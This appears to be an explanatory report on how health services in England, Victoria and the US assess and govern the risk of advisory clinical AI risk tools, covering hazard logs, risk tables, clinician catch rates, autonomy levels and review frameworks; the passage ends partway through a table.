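# How health services assess the risk of an AI tool that only advises clinicians

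## How a health service rates the risk of an AI tool

An AI risk tool is software that uses a statistical or machine-learning model to estimate a patient's chance of an event, such as an emergency admission or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Many of these tools only advise. They display a score or warning, and a nurse or doctor decides what to do. Before a hospital starts using a tool, it has to judge how much harm the tool could do. That judgment determines how much evidence the hospital asks for and how closely the tool is monitored afterwards. Many assessors give advisory tools a low risk rating because a clinician makes the decision.

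Joseph (2025), in *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI*, describes a tool, similar to a risk score, that estimated each day how much longer an inpatient would stay, so that case managers could arrange rehabilitation beds and paperwork in advance. A governance council reviewed the tool before launch and considered the direct risk to patients low, because the prediction was advisory and did not drive clinical actions. The council also considered how an estimate could be wrong. Some errors would lead staff to review a patient earlier than necessary, which the council regarded as harmless. If an estimate was too optimistic, staff would go back to their typical procedures. The council required that clinicians not discharge anyone based on the estimate alone, and that each estimate appear with the main factors behind it and a level of confidence.

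Joseph also reports that average stays for patients with complicated discharges fell by about 5–10% on the units that used the tool. This is hard to reconcile with the rating. If the estimates helped to shorten stays, they changed what happened to patients, and a stay can be too short. The hospital's leaders evidently saw this danger, since they told managers that the tool was not meant to pressure them into discharging people too soon.

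The case is good evidence of how a council can reason, but weak evidence of the tool's effects, because it is one author's account of a pilot that had no control group and compared each unit with its own earlier figures. The paper also describes the pilot inconsistently. The abstract places it in a single hospital, while the main text refers to a 48-hospital system and at one point mentions control sites.

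*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, an article from September 2026, distinguishes decision support, which leaves the clinician's own assessment largely as it was, from "effective decision influence", where the output shapes which options people consider and which one they prefer. A tool described as advisory can still have that influence if clinicians routinely defer to it. In Joseph's pilot, 78% of case managers had adopted the tool by the sixth week. The hospital wanted that uptake, but the more staff planned around the estimates, the less safe it was to assume that the estimates did not influence decisions.

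### Who approves a tool

Judgements like the council's are part of clinical governance, the arrangements that make a health service answerable for the safety and quality of its care. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, describe how this works at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. One standing committee oversees every predictive tool that affects patient care, which includes models that predict length of stay but not models that predict whether a patient will pay the bill. Its members include physicians, nurses, data scientists, IT staff and managers of clinical operations, as well as a law professor and staff from the diversity office, who bring expertise in ethics and equity. The committee sets up a sub-committee for each tool, made up of people who know the clinical problem.

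The person who wants the tool fills in the basic questions on an intake form, the committee considers the proposed use, and the sub-committee completes the rest of the form. Before approval, the tool undergoes local validation, which means testing it on the patients and records of the service that will use it. The sub-committee keeps meeting after launch to monitor performance. By the time Liao and colleagues published their account, the system had overseen ten deployments and two retirements, and had blocked one tool that performed too poorly to use. One of the retired models had predicted crowded days in an emergency department so that the hospital could call in an extra doctor. It was no longer needed after patient numbers rose and the hospital increased its daily staffing.

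Most published schemes include similar steps. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 schemes and found a multidisciplinary body in all of them, validation or evaluation in 18, risk assessment in 17 and monitoring in 16. Only nine cover integration, which the review defines as working out how a tool will fit or alter existing clinical workflows. This gap matters for tools that only make recommendations, because saying that a clinician will review the output makes an assumption about workflow.

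Some health services sort tools by risk first because a committee cannot study every tool at length. Wells, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe how a large US health system does this in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*. The leader responsible for a tool describes its use, expected benefits and worst-case scenarios. A data scientist then works through ten screening questions, and the tool counts as low risk only if it passes all of them. About half of the tools reviewed so far have passed. Low-risk tools are typically back-office or cybersecurity software. Any tool that supports diagnosis, treatment or prevention goes to a longer review, even if a clinician makes the final decision.

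Joseph's length-of-stay tool would probably have had the same outcome, because another screening question covers decisions in areas with existing disparities, such as access to healthcare resources. The council there had found the first version of the model slightly less accurate for patients in several minority service lines, and the developers refitted it.

A tool rated high-risk in the longer review goes to a governance committee, which can allow it under stricter conditions, send it to a pilot or research study, or refuse it. For every tool that goes live, the responsible leader must regularly confirm that its use, its data and the surrounding workflow have not changed, that the benefits are appearing and that no new risks have been found.

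### Hazards, controls and what remains

A hazard is a way a system could contribute to patient harm. With a length-of-stay tool, one hazard is an estimate that is too short for a frail patient who lives alone. If staff plan the discharge around that estimate, the patient may go home before anyone has arranged help there, then fall and break a hip. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and likelihood is how probable it is. Assessors combine the two into a risk rating. In England they use a scoring table, and in the Australian state of Victoria they use hospital forms that sort tools into tiers. A control is anything that makes the harm less likely or less severe, including a clinician's review. Residual risk is the risk that remains after assessors have taken the controls into account.

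Some invented numbers show how much depends on the review. Suppose that 5% of estimates are dangerously short, and that one in ten of those leads to harm if nobody corrects it. With no review at all, 5 patients in 1,000 come to harm. Now suppose that a discharge planner looks at every estimate. The planner's catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that he or she notices and corrects, and the remaining likelihood of harm is:

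error rate × (1 − catch rate) × chance that an uncorrected error does harm

With a catch rate of 80%, this comes to 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 patient in 1,000. With a catch rate of 20%, it is 4 in 1,000, only slightly better than the 5 in 1,000 expected with no review. An assessor could accurately write "a clinician reviews every estimate" in both cases. The planner's review makes broken hips less likely but does not make them less severe.

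Wells and colleagues chose not to calculate risk in this way. They argue that the necessary data rarely exist and that a composite score can hide an important individual risk. In their method, a small group agrees on the worst plausible harms and decides whether they are minor. If they are not, the group decides whether the workflow deals with them well enough. Their example of an adequate workflow is one with human review before an action. Such review can bring a tool with more than minor harms to a moderate rating, but a tool that could do significant harm stays in the high category even with a reviewer. None of the ten screening questions or the sixteen questions in the longer review is about a measured catch rate.

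### Where advice turns into action

A recommendation-only tool shows a score, an alert or a suggestion but takes no action itself. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of autonomy, which help show exactly where that category ends. The examples in the table are illustrative, and all describe a tool that monitors for sepsis.

| Level | Name | Illustration |
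|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Displays the patient's temperature, pulse and blood results as trends |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Warns of probable sepsis and suggests antibiotics |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Fills in the antibiotic order and sends it when a doctor approves |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Orders a blood test within agreed limits, without asking about this patient |
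| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Adjusts treatment over time as new results arrive |

Tools that only make recommendations are at levels A0 and A1. The step to A2 is easy to overlook because a clinician still makes the final decision. At A1, a doctor who agrees with the warning has to choose a drug and a dose and write the order. At A2, the software has already prepared the order, and the doctor can approve it with one click. Liu and Liu therefore require authorisation at this level to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A click is explicit, but a doctor can click without being informed. From A3 upwards, the software can act without anyone authorising the particular case at the time.

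Liu and Liu classify a task and its action within a given workflow, so the same product can be rated A1 on one ward and A2 on another where the hospital has switched on pre-filled orders. They also want each grant of authority to be supported by a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Other writers place the main distinction later, between recommending an action and carrying it out. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, a July 2026 article, calls this distinction critical, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review, stresses that drafting orders for approval involves less agency than placing them. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) has four levels and puts most products now on sale in the lowest two, assistive and semi-autonomous.

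Utah's AI policy office went for three classes in a draft law that it posted in November 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a newsletter's summary of the text, a system is assistive if it takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision". On that wording a pre-filled order waiting for a click seems to share a class with a plain suggestion. But the draft treats a system that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review as autonomous, and it names five practices that fall short of such review:

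- spot checks, in which a clinician looks at some outputs and lets the rest through;
- review that comes only once the patient has received the result;
- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete;
- an opt-out arrangement, under which a clinician's silence counts as approval;
- review by a clinician who is overloaded, rushed or short of the facts needed to judge the case.

A hospital whose doctors clicked through pre-filled orders under those conditions might find that its tool was no longer assistive at all.

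### What counts towards a low rating

Assessors consider a tool's place on the scale, the patients, the setting and what happens as a result of its output. Six considerations tend to lower a rating, and each rests on an assumption.

- A clinician decides. Joseph's council gave this reason first, and Wells and colleagues count it as mitigation. It assumes that the clinician forms a separate judgement and overrules the tool when the tool is wrong.
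- There is time to check. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, includes the timing of an output within the clinical workflow among the features that bear on risk, in IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). The assumption is that clinicians will spend the available time on checking.
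- The basis of the advice is visible. Joseph's council insisted on this, and in FAIR-AI an output that users would struggle to understand triggers the longer review. It assumes that a clinician who can see the reasons can tell from them when the advice is bad.
- Usual care continues for everyone. This was the council's answer to estimates that were too optimistic. It assumes that patients whom the tool does not flag get the same attention as they did before it arrived.
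- The action is reversible. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, a framework from June 2026, calls for closer review where harm could be irreversible, and reserves its assistive tier for low-risk outputs that are easy to verify and do not directly enable an action. Reversibility assumes that somebody notices the mistake while there is still time to undo it.
- The condition is not critical. IMDRF distinguishes critical, serious and non-serious conditions, and *Navigating Healthcare AI Governance*, a 2025 proposal for hospitals, rates help with non-critical decisions as low risk but the prediction of deterioration in intensive care as high. The assumption is that a mild condition puts a ceiling on the harm that a wrong output can do.

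Several of these assumptions concern how people behave when they use a tool, which two well-known tendencies can affect. The first is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's output, or the lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. This matters when the tool misses a case, meaning that it does not flag a patient who has or will have the condition. No alert prompts anyone to review that patient, so the only protection is the care that staff would have given anyway. The second tendency is to stop looking for a diagnosis too early. Krieger (2026), in *Clinical cognition in the age of cardiovascular AI*, warns that a low-risk label can have this effect.

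Alert fatigue, the decline in attention to alerts when many of them are false or unhelpful, has the opposite effect, since it may lead a clinician to dismiss a correct warning. Experiments have measured how often clinicians catch wrong advice, but an assessor who has only the intake form will not see either tendency in it. Krieger adds a third problem, "responsibility drift", in which everyone assumes that someone else has checked the output. In Joseph's hospital, the nurse manager, the case manager and the discharging doctor could each have assumed this about the same estimate.

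## England: scoring hazards before an AI tool goes live

UW Health and the health system behind FAIR-AI wrote their own rules for reviewing AI tools, but hospitals in England work under two national standards. These cover all health software, from electronic patient records to AI risk tools. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the product. The first versions appeared in 2009. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the official entry for DCB0160, records that the current versions date from 2018, when the NHS extended their scope to medical devices.

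### Two standards, two assessments

Both standards require the organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer. NHS England's guidance for general practices describes this person as a senior clinician with a current professional registration and training in clinical risk management. The officer runs or oversees workshops in which staff go through the product's functions and ask "what if" questions. For a tool that monitors patients for deterioration, they might ask what happens if a blood result arrives late, or if a nurse enters a temperature in the wrong patient's record.

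The answers go into a hazard log, which lists each hazard with its possible effect on patients, the controls and the final risk rating. The safety case is the argument, based on the log and other evidence, that the system is safe to release.

A manufacturer can prepare one safety case for a product and reuse it for every customer. Each hospital has to make its own assessment, even if a neighbouring hospital has already assessed the same product (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, 2025). Separate assessments are needed because software that is safe in one hospital can be dangerous in another.

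*Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, a May 2026 report by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), describes a four-year-old girl who received ten times the intended dose of a blood-thinning drug on five occasions over one weekend. A later scan showed a new bleed in her brain. The hospital had adapted an adult prescribing system for use with children, and staff did not clearly understand the hazards this created. HSSIB also cites a national testing programme in which hospitals with the same manufacturer's prescribing software differed markedly in how well it guarded against prescribing errors. Local set-up and maintenance affected safety more than the manufacturer's design did.

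Manufacturers cannot control every hazard themselves, so they leave some for others to manage. The PRSB, which writes standards for patient records, describes doing this in its *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*. It dealt with some risks in the design of its referral standard and transferred others, with guidance, to the organisations that would implement the standard. It added that this guidance needed to become a requirement for them.

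The manufacturer of a tool that flags deteriorating patients might list "tool does not flag a patient who is getting worse" in its hazard log, with "nurses continue their routine observations" as the control. The manufacturer cannot ensure this happens, because it depends on how many nurses are on the ward, including at night. If the hospital copies the manufacturer's risk rating without checking, it may be relying on a control that does not exist. NHS England therefore tells general practices to study the manufacturer's assessment, re-evaluate it and form their own.

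NHS England staff told HSSIB that the safety officer describes the hazards, the controls and the residual risk, and that the hospital's executives decide whether to go ahead. Other people told the investigators that it was not always clear whether the officer or the executives were accountable.

### The risk table

For each hazard, assessors choose a severity and a likelihood, then look up the resulting rating in a table. This version of the table comes from the safety case for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, which concerns the information in shared care records.

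| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Severity depends on the kind of harm and on whether it affects one patient or several. The death of one patient counts as major, and the deaths of several count as catastrophic. A severe injury from which the patient should soon recover is considerable for one patient and major for several. A minor injury with a quick recovery is minor for one patient and significant for several.

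The likelihood bands are defined in words rather than numbers. "Very high" means the harm is certain or almost certain, and "high" means assessors would expect it in most cases. "Medium" means the harm is possible. "Low" means it could happen but in the great majority of cases will not, and "very low" means the chance is negligible or nearly negligible.

The rating determines what the organisation has to do next.

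| Rating | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| 5 | Unacceptable. The organisation must eliminate the risk or reduce it to an acceptable level. |
| 4 | Unacceptable, with the same duty. |
| 3 | Undesirable. The organisation should try to reduce the risk, and may accept it only if further reduction is impractical. |
| 2 | Tolerable if further reduction would cost more than it is worth. |
| 1 | Acceptable. No further action is necessary. |

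Guidance published with the NHS's *111 Referral Standard* advises suppliers and local organisations to aim for a rating of 2 or better. The advice concerns standards for patient records and is not a rule for AI tools, but it suggests what final rating assessors will want.

### Scoring a missed deterioration

An AI tool might read patients' vital signs and blood results and warn ward staff when someone is likely to become seriously ill. If it does not flag a man whose pneumonia is getting worse, the doctor on call could see the flagged patients first, and the man could die before anyone examines him.

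A single death counts as a major consequence, so the rating is 5 if the likelihood is very high, 4 if it is high, 3 if it is medium or low, and 2 if it is very low. To reach 2, the assessor has to show that the chance of such a death is negligible or nearly so. If the main control is review by ward staff, the assessor has to show that staff will notice almost every deteriorating patient whom the tool misses. Showing that they will usually notice supports a likelihood of low, which gives the same rating as medium.

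The hospital may still switch on a tool with a rating of 3, but it has to explain why it cannot reasonably do more, such as having a senior nurse look through the unflagged patients every evening. With a rating of 2, it could decline to add that check by arguing that the nurse's time would cost more than the extra safety was worth. A hospital that is optimistic about clinical review can therefore justify the lower rating and avoid adding another safeguard.

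The severity does change if one fault can affect several patients. Suppose a connection fails overnight, blood pressure readings stop arriving, and the tool treats the missing readings as normal. It stops flagging patients on six wards, and two patients die. The severity is now catastrophic, and the rating cannot fall below 3 however good the review is. Software faults have affected large numbers of patients. Oskrochi and colleagues mention an error in QRISK2, a risk calculator, after which clinicians had to review seven years' worth of wrongly scored patients.

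A useful hazard log therefore has separate entries for a misjudgement about one patient and a fault that affects many. If the assessor records only the misjudgement, the tool can score 2 even though it also has a hazard that can never score below 3. The two hazards also need different controls. During the overnight failure, staff might notice that the tool is unusually quiet, or they might assume it is a calm night. An alarm that sounds when readings stop arriving would be more dependable.

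### The arithmetic behind the rating

An assessor can fill in the whole table without ever estimating how many of the tool's errors get past the staff. The calculation is short:

uncaught errors = patients scored × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a hospital's tool scores 20,000 patients a year and is wrong about 1% of them, or 200 patients. Staff would miss 10 of these errors if they caught 95%, and 80 if they caught 60%. Assessors could record the likelihood as "low" in the hazard log in both cases.

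A single catch rate can also mislead, because staff discover false alerts and missed cases in different ways. A false alert names a patient, so a nurse can check on them, find them sitting up and eating lunch, and dismiss it. To catch a missed case, someone has to notice the deterioration without an alert, among many patients the tool was right not to flag.

HSSIB describes a death that followed a missing prompt of this kind, although no AI was involved. An older man's blood-thinning drug was paused because of a nosebleed and stayed paused while he waited for a procedure. Staff meant to restart it afterwards but did so late, and the prescribing system had no prompt to remind them. Two days after the procedure he had a stroke and died.

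Suppose that 160 of the 200 wrong outputs are false alerts and 40 are missed cases, and that staff catch 95% of the false alerts but only half of the missed cases.

| Type of error | Number | Catch rate | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alert | 160 | 95% | 152 | 8 |
| Missed case | 40 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| All errors | 200 | 86% | 172 | 28 |

The overall catch rate is 86%, but 20 of the 28 uncaught errors are missed cases, which are the errors most likely to result in a death.

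The difference could be smaller, or reversed. On a ward where nurses measure every patient's vital signs at fixed times and act on them whatever the tool shows, they may pick up most cases the tool misses. On a ward with many false alerts, alert fatigue may lead staff to dismiss correct ones too. Researchers have measured catch rates in experiments, but a hospital needs to know what happens on its own wards. It can count false alerts from the tool's records. To find missed cases, it has to check, for each patient who deteriorated, whether the tool had flagged them and, if not, when staff noticed.

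Incident reports are a poor guide to how likely a harm is. HSSIB searched the national reporting system and found 127 reports of incidents attributed specifically to electronic prescribing. Many were incomplete, and some did not make clear what had happened. HSSIB also points out that the person filing a report may not realise that software contributed to the incident. This seems especially likely when the software contributed by doing nothing. An assessor therefore can't conclude much from finding few reports about a deterioration tool.

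The likelihood bands also do not specify whether assessors should consider the risk to each patient or to the whole hospital over a year. If one in ten of the 20 uncaught missed cases ends in a death, the hospital has two such deaths a year. For each patient the tool scores, the chance is 1 in 10,000, which an assessor could fairly call negligible, giving a likelihood of very low and a rating of 2. For the hospital, at least one death in a year is highly likely, giving a likelihood of very high and a rating of 5. A hazard log is much easier to judge if it gives the expected number of deaths alongside the rating.

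### Which controls count at the start

Hazard logs in England usually contain two ratings for each hazard, one before and one after the assessor takes extra controls into account. NHS England's template calls these the initial and residual risk, and includes a column for "existing controls". Practitioners disagree about what belongs in that column. Safehand, a consultancy that trains safety officers, reports that the question comes up on every one of the 25 or more courses it runs each year. This is one firm's experience, but the wording of the official guidance helps explain the disagreement.

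The guidance describes existing controls as measures that are "currently in place" and will remain so after the product goes live. This implies that additional controls are ones the hospital might introduce later. But the hospital decides whether to go live on the basis of the residual risk, which depends on the additional controls. Safehand objects that the hospital would then be relying on safeguards it does not yet have. The definition also causes a problem after launch, because any new controls the hospital has introduced are then "currently in place", so they ought to count as existing controls and reduce the initial risk. Safehand argues that, by common sense, they should reduce the residual risk instead.

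The choice affects how much a hospital appears to have done. Suppose the deterioration tool's assessor thinks that nurses' routine observations reduce the likelihood of a death from high to low, and that local validation and an alarm for missing data reduce it to very low.

| | Observations as an existing control | Observations as an additional control |
|---|---|---|
| Initial risk | Low likelihood, major severity: 3 | High likelihood, major severity: 4 |
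| Additional controls | Local validation, missing-data alarm | Observations, local validation, missing-data alarm |
| Residual risk | Very low likelihood, major severity: 2 | Very low likelihood, major severity: 2 |

The final rating is the same, but in the right-hand column the hospital seems to have made an unacceptable risk tolerable, partly through something its nurses were already doing. The more serious danger is that an assessor could count the nurses' vigilance twice, first to justify a low initial likelihood and then, as a new control called "clinical staff review all patients", to lower it to very low.

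Safehand's own convention would prevent this. It treats normal clinical practice, professional training and the limits of the product's intended purpose as existing controls, and all others as additional. Under it, the initial risk rating already takes into account that the tool only advises, so the hospital would need some other safeguard to justify a lower residual rating.

### Who checks that hospitals comply

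HSSIB found in May 2026 that no national body oversaw or enforced compliance with the two standards. NHS England receives no information about whether hospital trusts, the bodies that run NHS hospitals, comply, and takes no action against those that do not. Staff at one trust contrasted this with what happens if they fail to meet information governance rules. Some NHS England staff believed that enforcement was the job of the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and care providers in England. They had asked the CQC to clarify this, but the matter was still unresolved.

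Manufacturers assess their own compliance when they apply to join the NHS's list of approved suppliers. Trusts then have to check the manufacturers' work as well as their own, and HSSIB found that some trusts lack the staff and expertise to do this well. HSSIB investigated only electronic prescribing, but it thinks its findings may apply to other digital technologies. It recommended that the CQC consider compliance with DCB0160 in the assessment frameworks it is developing, and that the government and NHS England give trusts more support.

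Oskrochi and colleagues had already found that the paperwork is often missing. Early in 2025, they sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations, and 204 replied. Of the deployed technologies for which the organisations gave assurance data, 17.3% had safety case reports under both standards and 70.1% had none. Only 13 organisations reported that all their technologies were fully assured.

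These figures cover all kinds of digital technology, so the rate for AI risk tools could be higher or lower. The researchers also counted documents without judging their quality, so a product with a safety case may still have a badly mistaken hazard log. Some products without a safety case may be harmless. The organisations probably counted their technologies in different ways, since one trust reported only three and another reported 1,115. Even so, the gap is too large to be explained by differences in counting.

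In August 2026, BMJ Group announced a follow-up by the same researchers on the causes. They point to poor understanding of the standards, weak governance, ineffective assurance processes and the practice of giving the safety officer's job to someone who already has another one. Trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average, and the written comments suggested that even this was an overestimate. The average trust in the 2025 survey had deployed 107 technologies, or roughly 80 for each full-time officer. An officer with that workload is unlikely to have a week to spend on a ward finding out how many missed cases the nurses catch.

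### The 2026 review

NHS England began reviewing both standards in December 2024, partly because of the clinical risks of AI, according to Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024). NHS England held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025 with manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and other experts. The groups' conclusions are in the background paper to its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

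All the groups wanted the standards to remain mandatory, with stronger checks on compliance and clearer consequences for organisations that do not comply. They said AI governance and monitoring after launch were among the areas that needed more attention. Many participants favoured a tiered approach, with stricter requirements for high-risk products.

NHS England then held a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. One of the 41 questions was whether lower-risk products should have to meet fewer requirements. If NHS England adopts that idea, a low rating could reduce the evidence a hospital has to collect, and manufacturers would have a stronger reason to emphasise that their tools only advise.

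In the consultation, NHS England treated AI mainly as a matter for guidance. It asked in the optional part of the questionnaire whether the implementation guidance should extend to AI-enabled technology, but said that changes to the standards themselves would probably come from answers to another part. It did not ask how much credit an assessor may give to a clinician's review, or what evidence should support that credit. Respondents could still raise this, because NHS England invited them to identify missing requirements and terms that need a clearer definition.

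NHS England also asked whether to replace the standards. Medical device manufacturers already have an international risk management standard, ISO 14971, which NHS guidance describes as the basis of regulators' expectations about device safety. A company that follows both the ISO and NHS standards has to document many of the same hazards twice. But ISO 14971 is written for manufacturers, and much of the risk of an advisory tool arises in the hospital, from its staffing, its records and the way people respond to alerts. DCB0160 requires the hospital to examine those things and put a named clinician in charge of the work. The focus groups concluded that no existing standard could adequately replace the current two. Some members work with the standards professionally and might be expected to defend them, but they were also well placed to know of an alternative.

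The NHS would also lose much experience if it started again. NHS England says the past 15 years have produced thousands of trained safety officers. The low compliance figures are a weak argument for abolition, because a hospital that has never written a safety case provides no evidence about whether writing one would have helped.

Flashman (2026), chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, takes a similar view in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*. He calls the standards the right instrument but argues that organisations have reduced them to a documentation exercise for the sake of procurement. He wants patients to be involved in the process, digital incidents to feed into national learning, and safety officers to have more time, authority and protection. HSSIB heard that some staff believed following the risk management process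 was enough to ensure that patients were safe, which supports his criticism.

NHS England has promised to report on the consultation and set out how it proposes to revise the standards. The government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a separate National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare, as Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports.

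At present, NHS bodies must "have regard to" the two standards, meaning they must take them into account. Amendments that came into force in July 2025 and February 2026 allow revised standards to carry a full duty to comply, which can extend to IT suppliers. HSSIB reports that penalties are possible, but it could not establish how anyone would monitor compliance. The legal notices behind the current standards expire after July 2027, so NHS England has until then to issue new ones.

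## Victoria, Australia: screening questions and risk tiers

Health services in Victoria, Australia, begin by assessing the tool as a whole, whereas English assessors rate each hazard separately. Staff answer a short set of questions about the tool, and their answers determine how thorough the review will be. This is quicker, but the level of review then depends heavily on how a few questions are worded and who answers them.

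### How Alfred Health built its framework

The best-known Victorian form comes from Alfred Health, a large Melbourne health service now part of Bayside Health. It developed the form with Macquarie University and the Digital Health CRC, a research centre, in a project from October 2023 to March 2025, according to the centre's *Governance of AI applications in health service organisations*.

The researchers first did a scoping review, *Governance for safe and responsible AI in healthcare organisations*, in which they checked 77 frameworks for four components: guiding principles, a way to assess tools, attention to the stages of a tool's life, and an oversight mechanism such as a committee. Only ten frameworks had all four, and only 15 had an oversight mechanism. The team then studied documents, interviewed people who work in health care and AI governance, and took a draft to workshops. *From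 Principles to Practice* presents the result. Patient Safety Learning lists the paper as a September 2026 publication in *BMJ Digital Health and AI*.

The team also tried the checklist on three tools. digifella's *BMJ Review* (2026), a reviewer's notes that reproduce parts of the manuscript, describes them:

- HEART, which Alfred Health built itself, suggests inpatients who may be suited to care at home.
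- A commercial tool from the company Aidoc flags urgent findings on CT scans, such as brain bleeds, so that radiologists read those scans sooner.
- A tool developed jointly by a university and the hospital classifies infections with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile* for surveillance reports.

The staff responsible for each tool thought aloud as they filled in the checklist, so the researchers could hear where a question was unclear. This is a good way to find out whether people can use a form, but it can't show whether the tools rated low-risk go on to do less harm. People made the final decision with all three tools, so the trial also didn't test the checklist on a tool that acts alone. The study's protocol, *Developing an AI Governance Framework for Safe and Responsible AI*, acknowledges as a limitation that the study covers only one organisation.

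The Victorian government has endorsed the framework, and a second project is applying it at a health service in New South Wales.

### One question, three tiers

The checklist is part of *AI healthcare governance framework*, the supplement to the paper. A project team first answers three screening questions: whether the tool processes sensitive data, runs on the organisation's systems, or needs resources such as IT support. If any answer is yes, the proposal goes to the governance committee. Almost every AI risk tool will go to the committee, because it has to read patient records.

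The team then completes the intake questions. The eighth is about the level of clinical risk and includes an example for each answer. The framework also suggests how often a health service could review tools at each level once they are in use.

| Risk level | Example on the form | Suggested reviews after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No direct patient impact, informative only | Within 12 months, then ad hoc or in routine IT audits |
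| Moderate | Informs care but requires clinician judgement | At 6 and 12 months, then every 2 years |
| High | Autonomous or high-risk decision-making | At 3, 6 and 12 months, then every year |

Applicants can also tick "unsure". The risk level, the tool's purpose and its stage of development determine whether the proposal gets a basic, targeted or full review. Each health service sets its own thresholds and has to resolve an inconsistency in the framework. Under one part, any tool that meets a gating criterion should have a full review, but under another, lower-risk tools can have a basic one.

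On this form, a tool is moderate-risk if a clinician makes the final decision, and low-risk only if it has no direct patient impact. A council rated Joseph's length-of-stay estimates low-risk because they were advisory, but they would probably be moderate-risk here because case managers used them to plan discharges.

However, the examples mostly describe who makes the decision and give little detail about how bad the harm could be. Software that suggests a diet leaflet and software that warns of sepsis both inform care and require judgement. An applicant could put the sepsis tool in the top tier because it contributes to high-risk decisions, but the form does not explain which decisions are high-risk.

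The tier affects how soon a scheduled review could find a problem. Suppose a laboratory renames a blood test two months after a tool's launch, and the tool stops receiving the results. A high-risk tool is due for review a month later, a moderate-risk one four months later, and a low-risk one possibly not until the end of the year. The framework lists events that should prompt an earlier review, including a significant drop in accuracy, an incident, a complaint or a major update. Most of these lead to an earlier review only if somebody notices the problem and reports it.

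### HEART: choosing patients for care at home

Hospital-in-the-home programmes treat people at home who would otherwise occupy a hospital bed. A nurse might visit daily to give intravenous antibiotics, for example. HEART, the Home-based Eligibility Analysis & Recommendation Tool, goes through Alfred Health's patient records twice a day and suggests the inpatients most likely to meet the programme's criteria. It supports clinicians' existing search for such patients.

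Under the form's wording, HEART is a moderate-risk tool because its suggestions inform care and a clinician has to judge them. This rating is based on the published wording and was not made by Alfred Health's own assessors. A lower rating would be hard to justify on the grounds that HEART only displays a list of names, since the hospital wants staff to act on the list, and a patient who goes home because of it has been affected.

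HEART can make two kinds of mistake, with very different consequences. It might suggest care at home for a woman with pneumonia whose test results look stable but who lives alone and becomes confused at night. If the team accepts the suggestion, she could deteriorate with nobody there to call for help. Her death would count as major in the English risk table. HEART might also fail to suggest a man who would have done well at home. He would stay in a hospital bed that someone else needs and might catch an infection there, but nurses would still be looking after him.

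Clinical review is a more promising control for HEART than for a deterioration alarm, because HEART's most dangerous error is a specific suggestion that a clinician has to consider before anything happens, whereas an alarm's is failing to sound. The review also has to be good, because programmes of this kind depend on careful selection to keep patients safe.

A similar tool in Melbourne, the HITH Eligibility Identifier, also uses data from the electronic medical record. Lim, Kitt-Thompson and colleagues (2026) describe in the *Internal Medicine Journal* how its developers worked out the algorithm and the workflow together, through repeated rounds of human-centred design, and validated the algorithm. Designing the two together makes sense because the same list of names could lead to a thorough assessment on one ward and a hurried phone call on another.

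*Development and evaluation of best practice advisory alert for patient eligibility* (2024) explains that hospitals can also use alerts in the electronic record to point out possible candidates to clinicians. A hospital can easily count how many of those candidates its clinicians refer to the home programme. For example, if an alert suggested 1,000 patients in a year and clinicians referred 250 of them, the clinicians would evidently not be accepting every suggestion.

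However, the low referral rate does not measure how many unsuitable patients the clinicians caught. Some of the other 750 patients may have been unsuitable, but some may have preferred to stay in hospital, and sometimes a busy doctor may have closed the alert without reading it. Some of the 250 referred patients may also have needed to stay in hospital. If 2% of them were unsafe at home, that would be five people. To find the catch rate, a hospital would have to identify the unsuitable patients among those the tool suggested, then count how many its clinicians turned down.

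Hospitals may buy such a tool to save time on chart review, which can also weaken clinicians' check on its advice. University of Utah Health (2026) says that choosing patients for its home programme often requires extensive chart review, and that its AI tool makes the process faster. A hospital contradicts itself if it relies on a full chart review in its risk assessment but assumes a shorter one in its business case. The two documents are consistent if the tool shortens only the search for candidates and clinicians still assess each candidate in full. A hospital could check whether they do by timing those assessments before and after launch.

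### The state's six questions

In May 2026 the Victorian Department of Health published *Governance Models for AI Solutions in Victorian Public Health Services*, guidance for all the state's public health services. It begins with five questions about whether a proposal is worth pursuing, such as whether there is a clearly defined problem and whether the service can afford the tool. If a proposal passes, staff answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to six questions about risk. The answers for HEART below are illustrative and based on the tool's published description.

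| Question | Possible answer for HEART |
|---|---|
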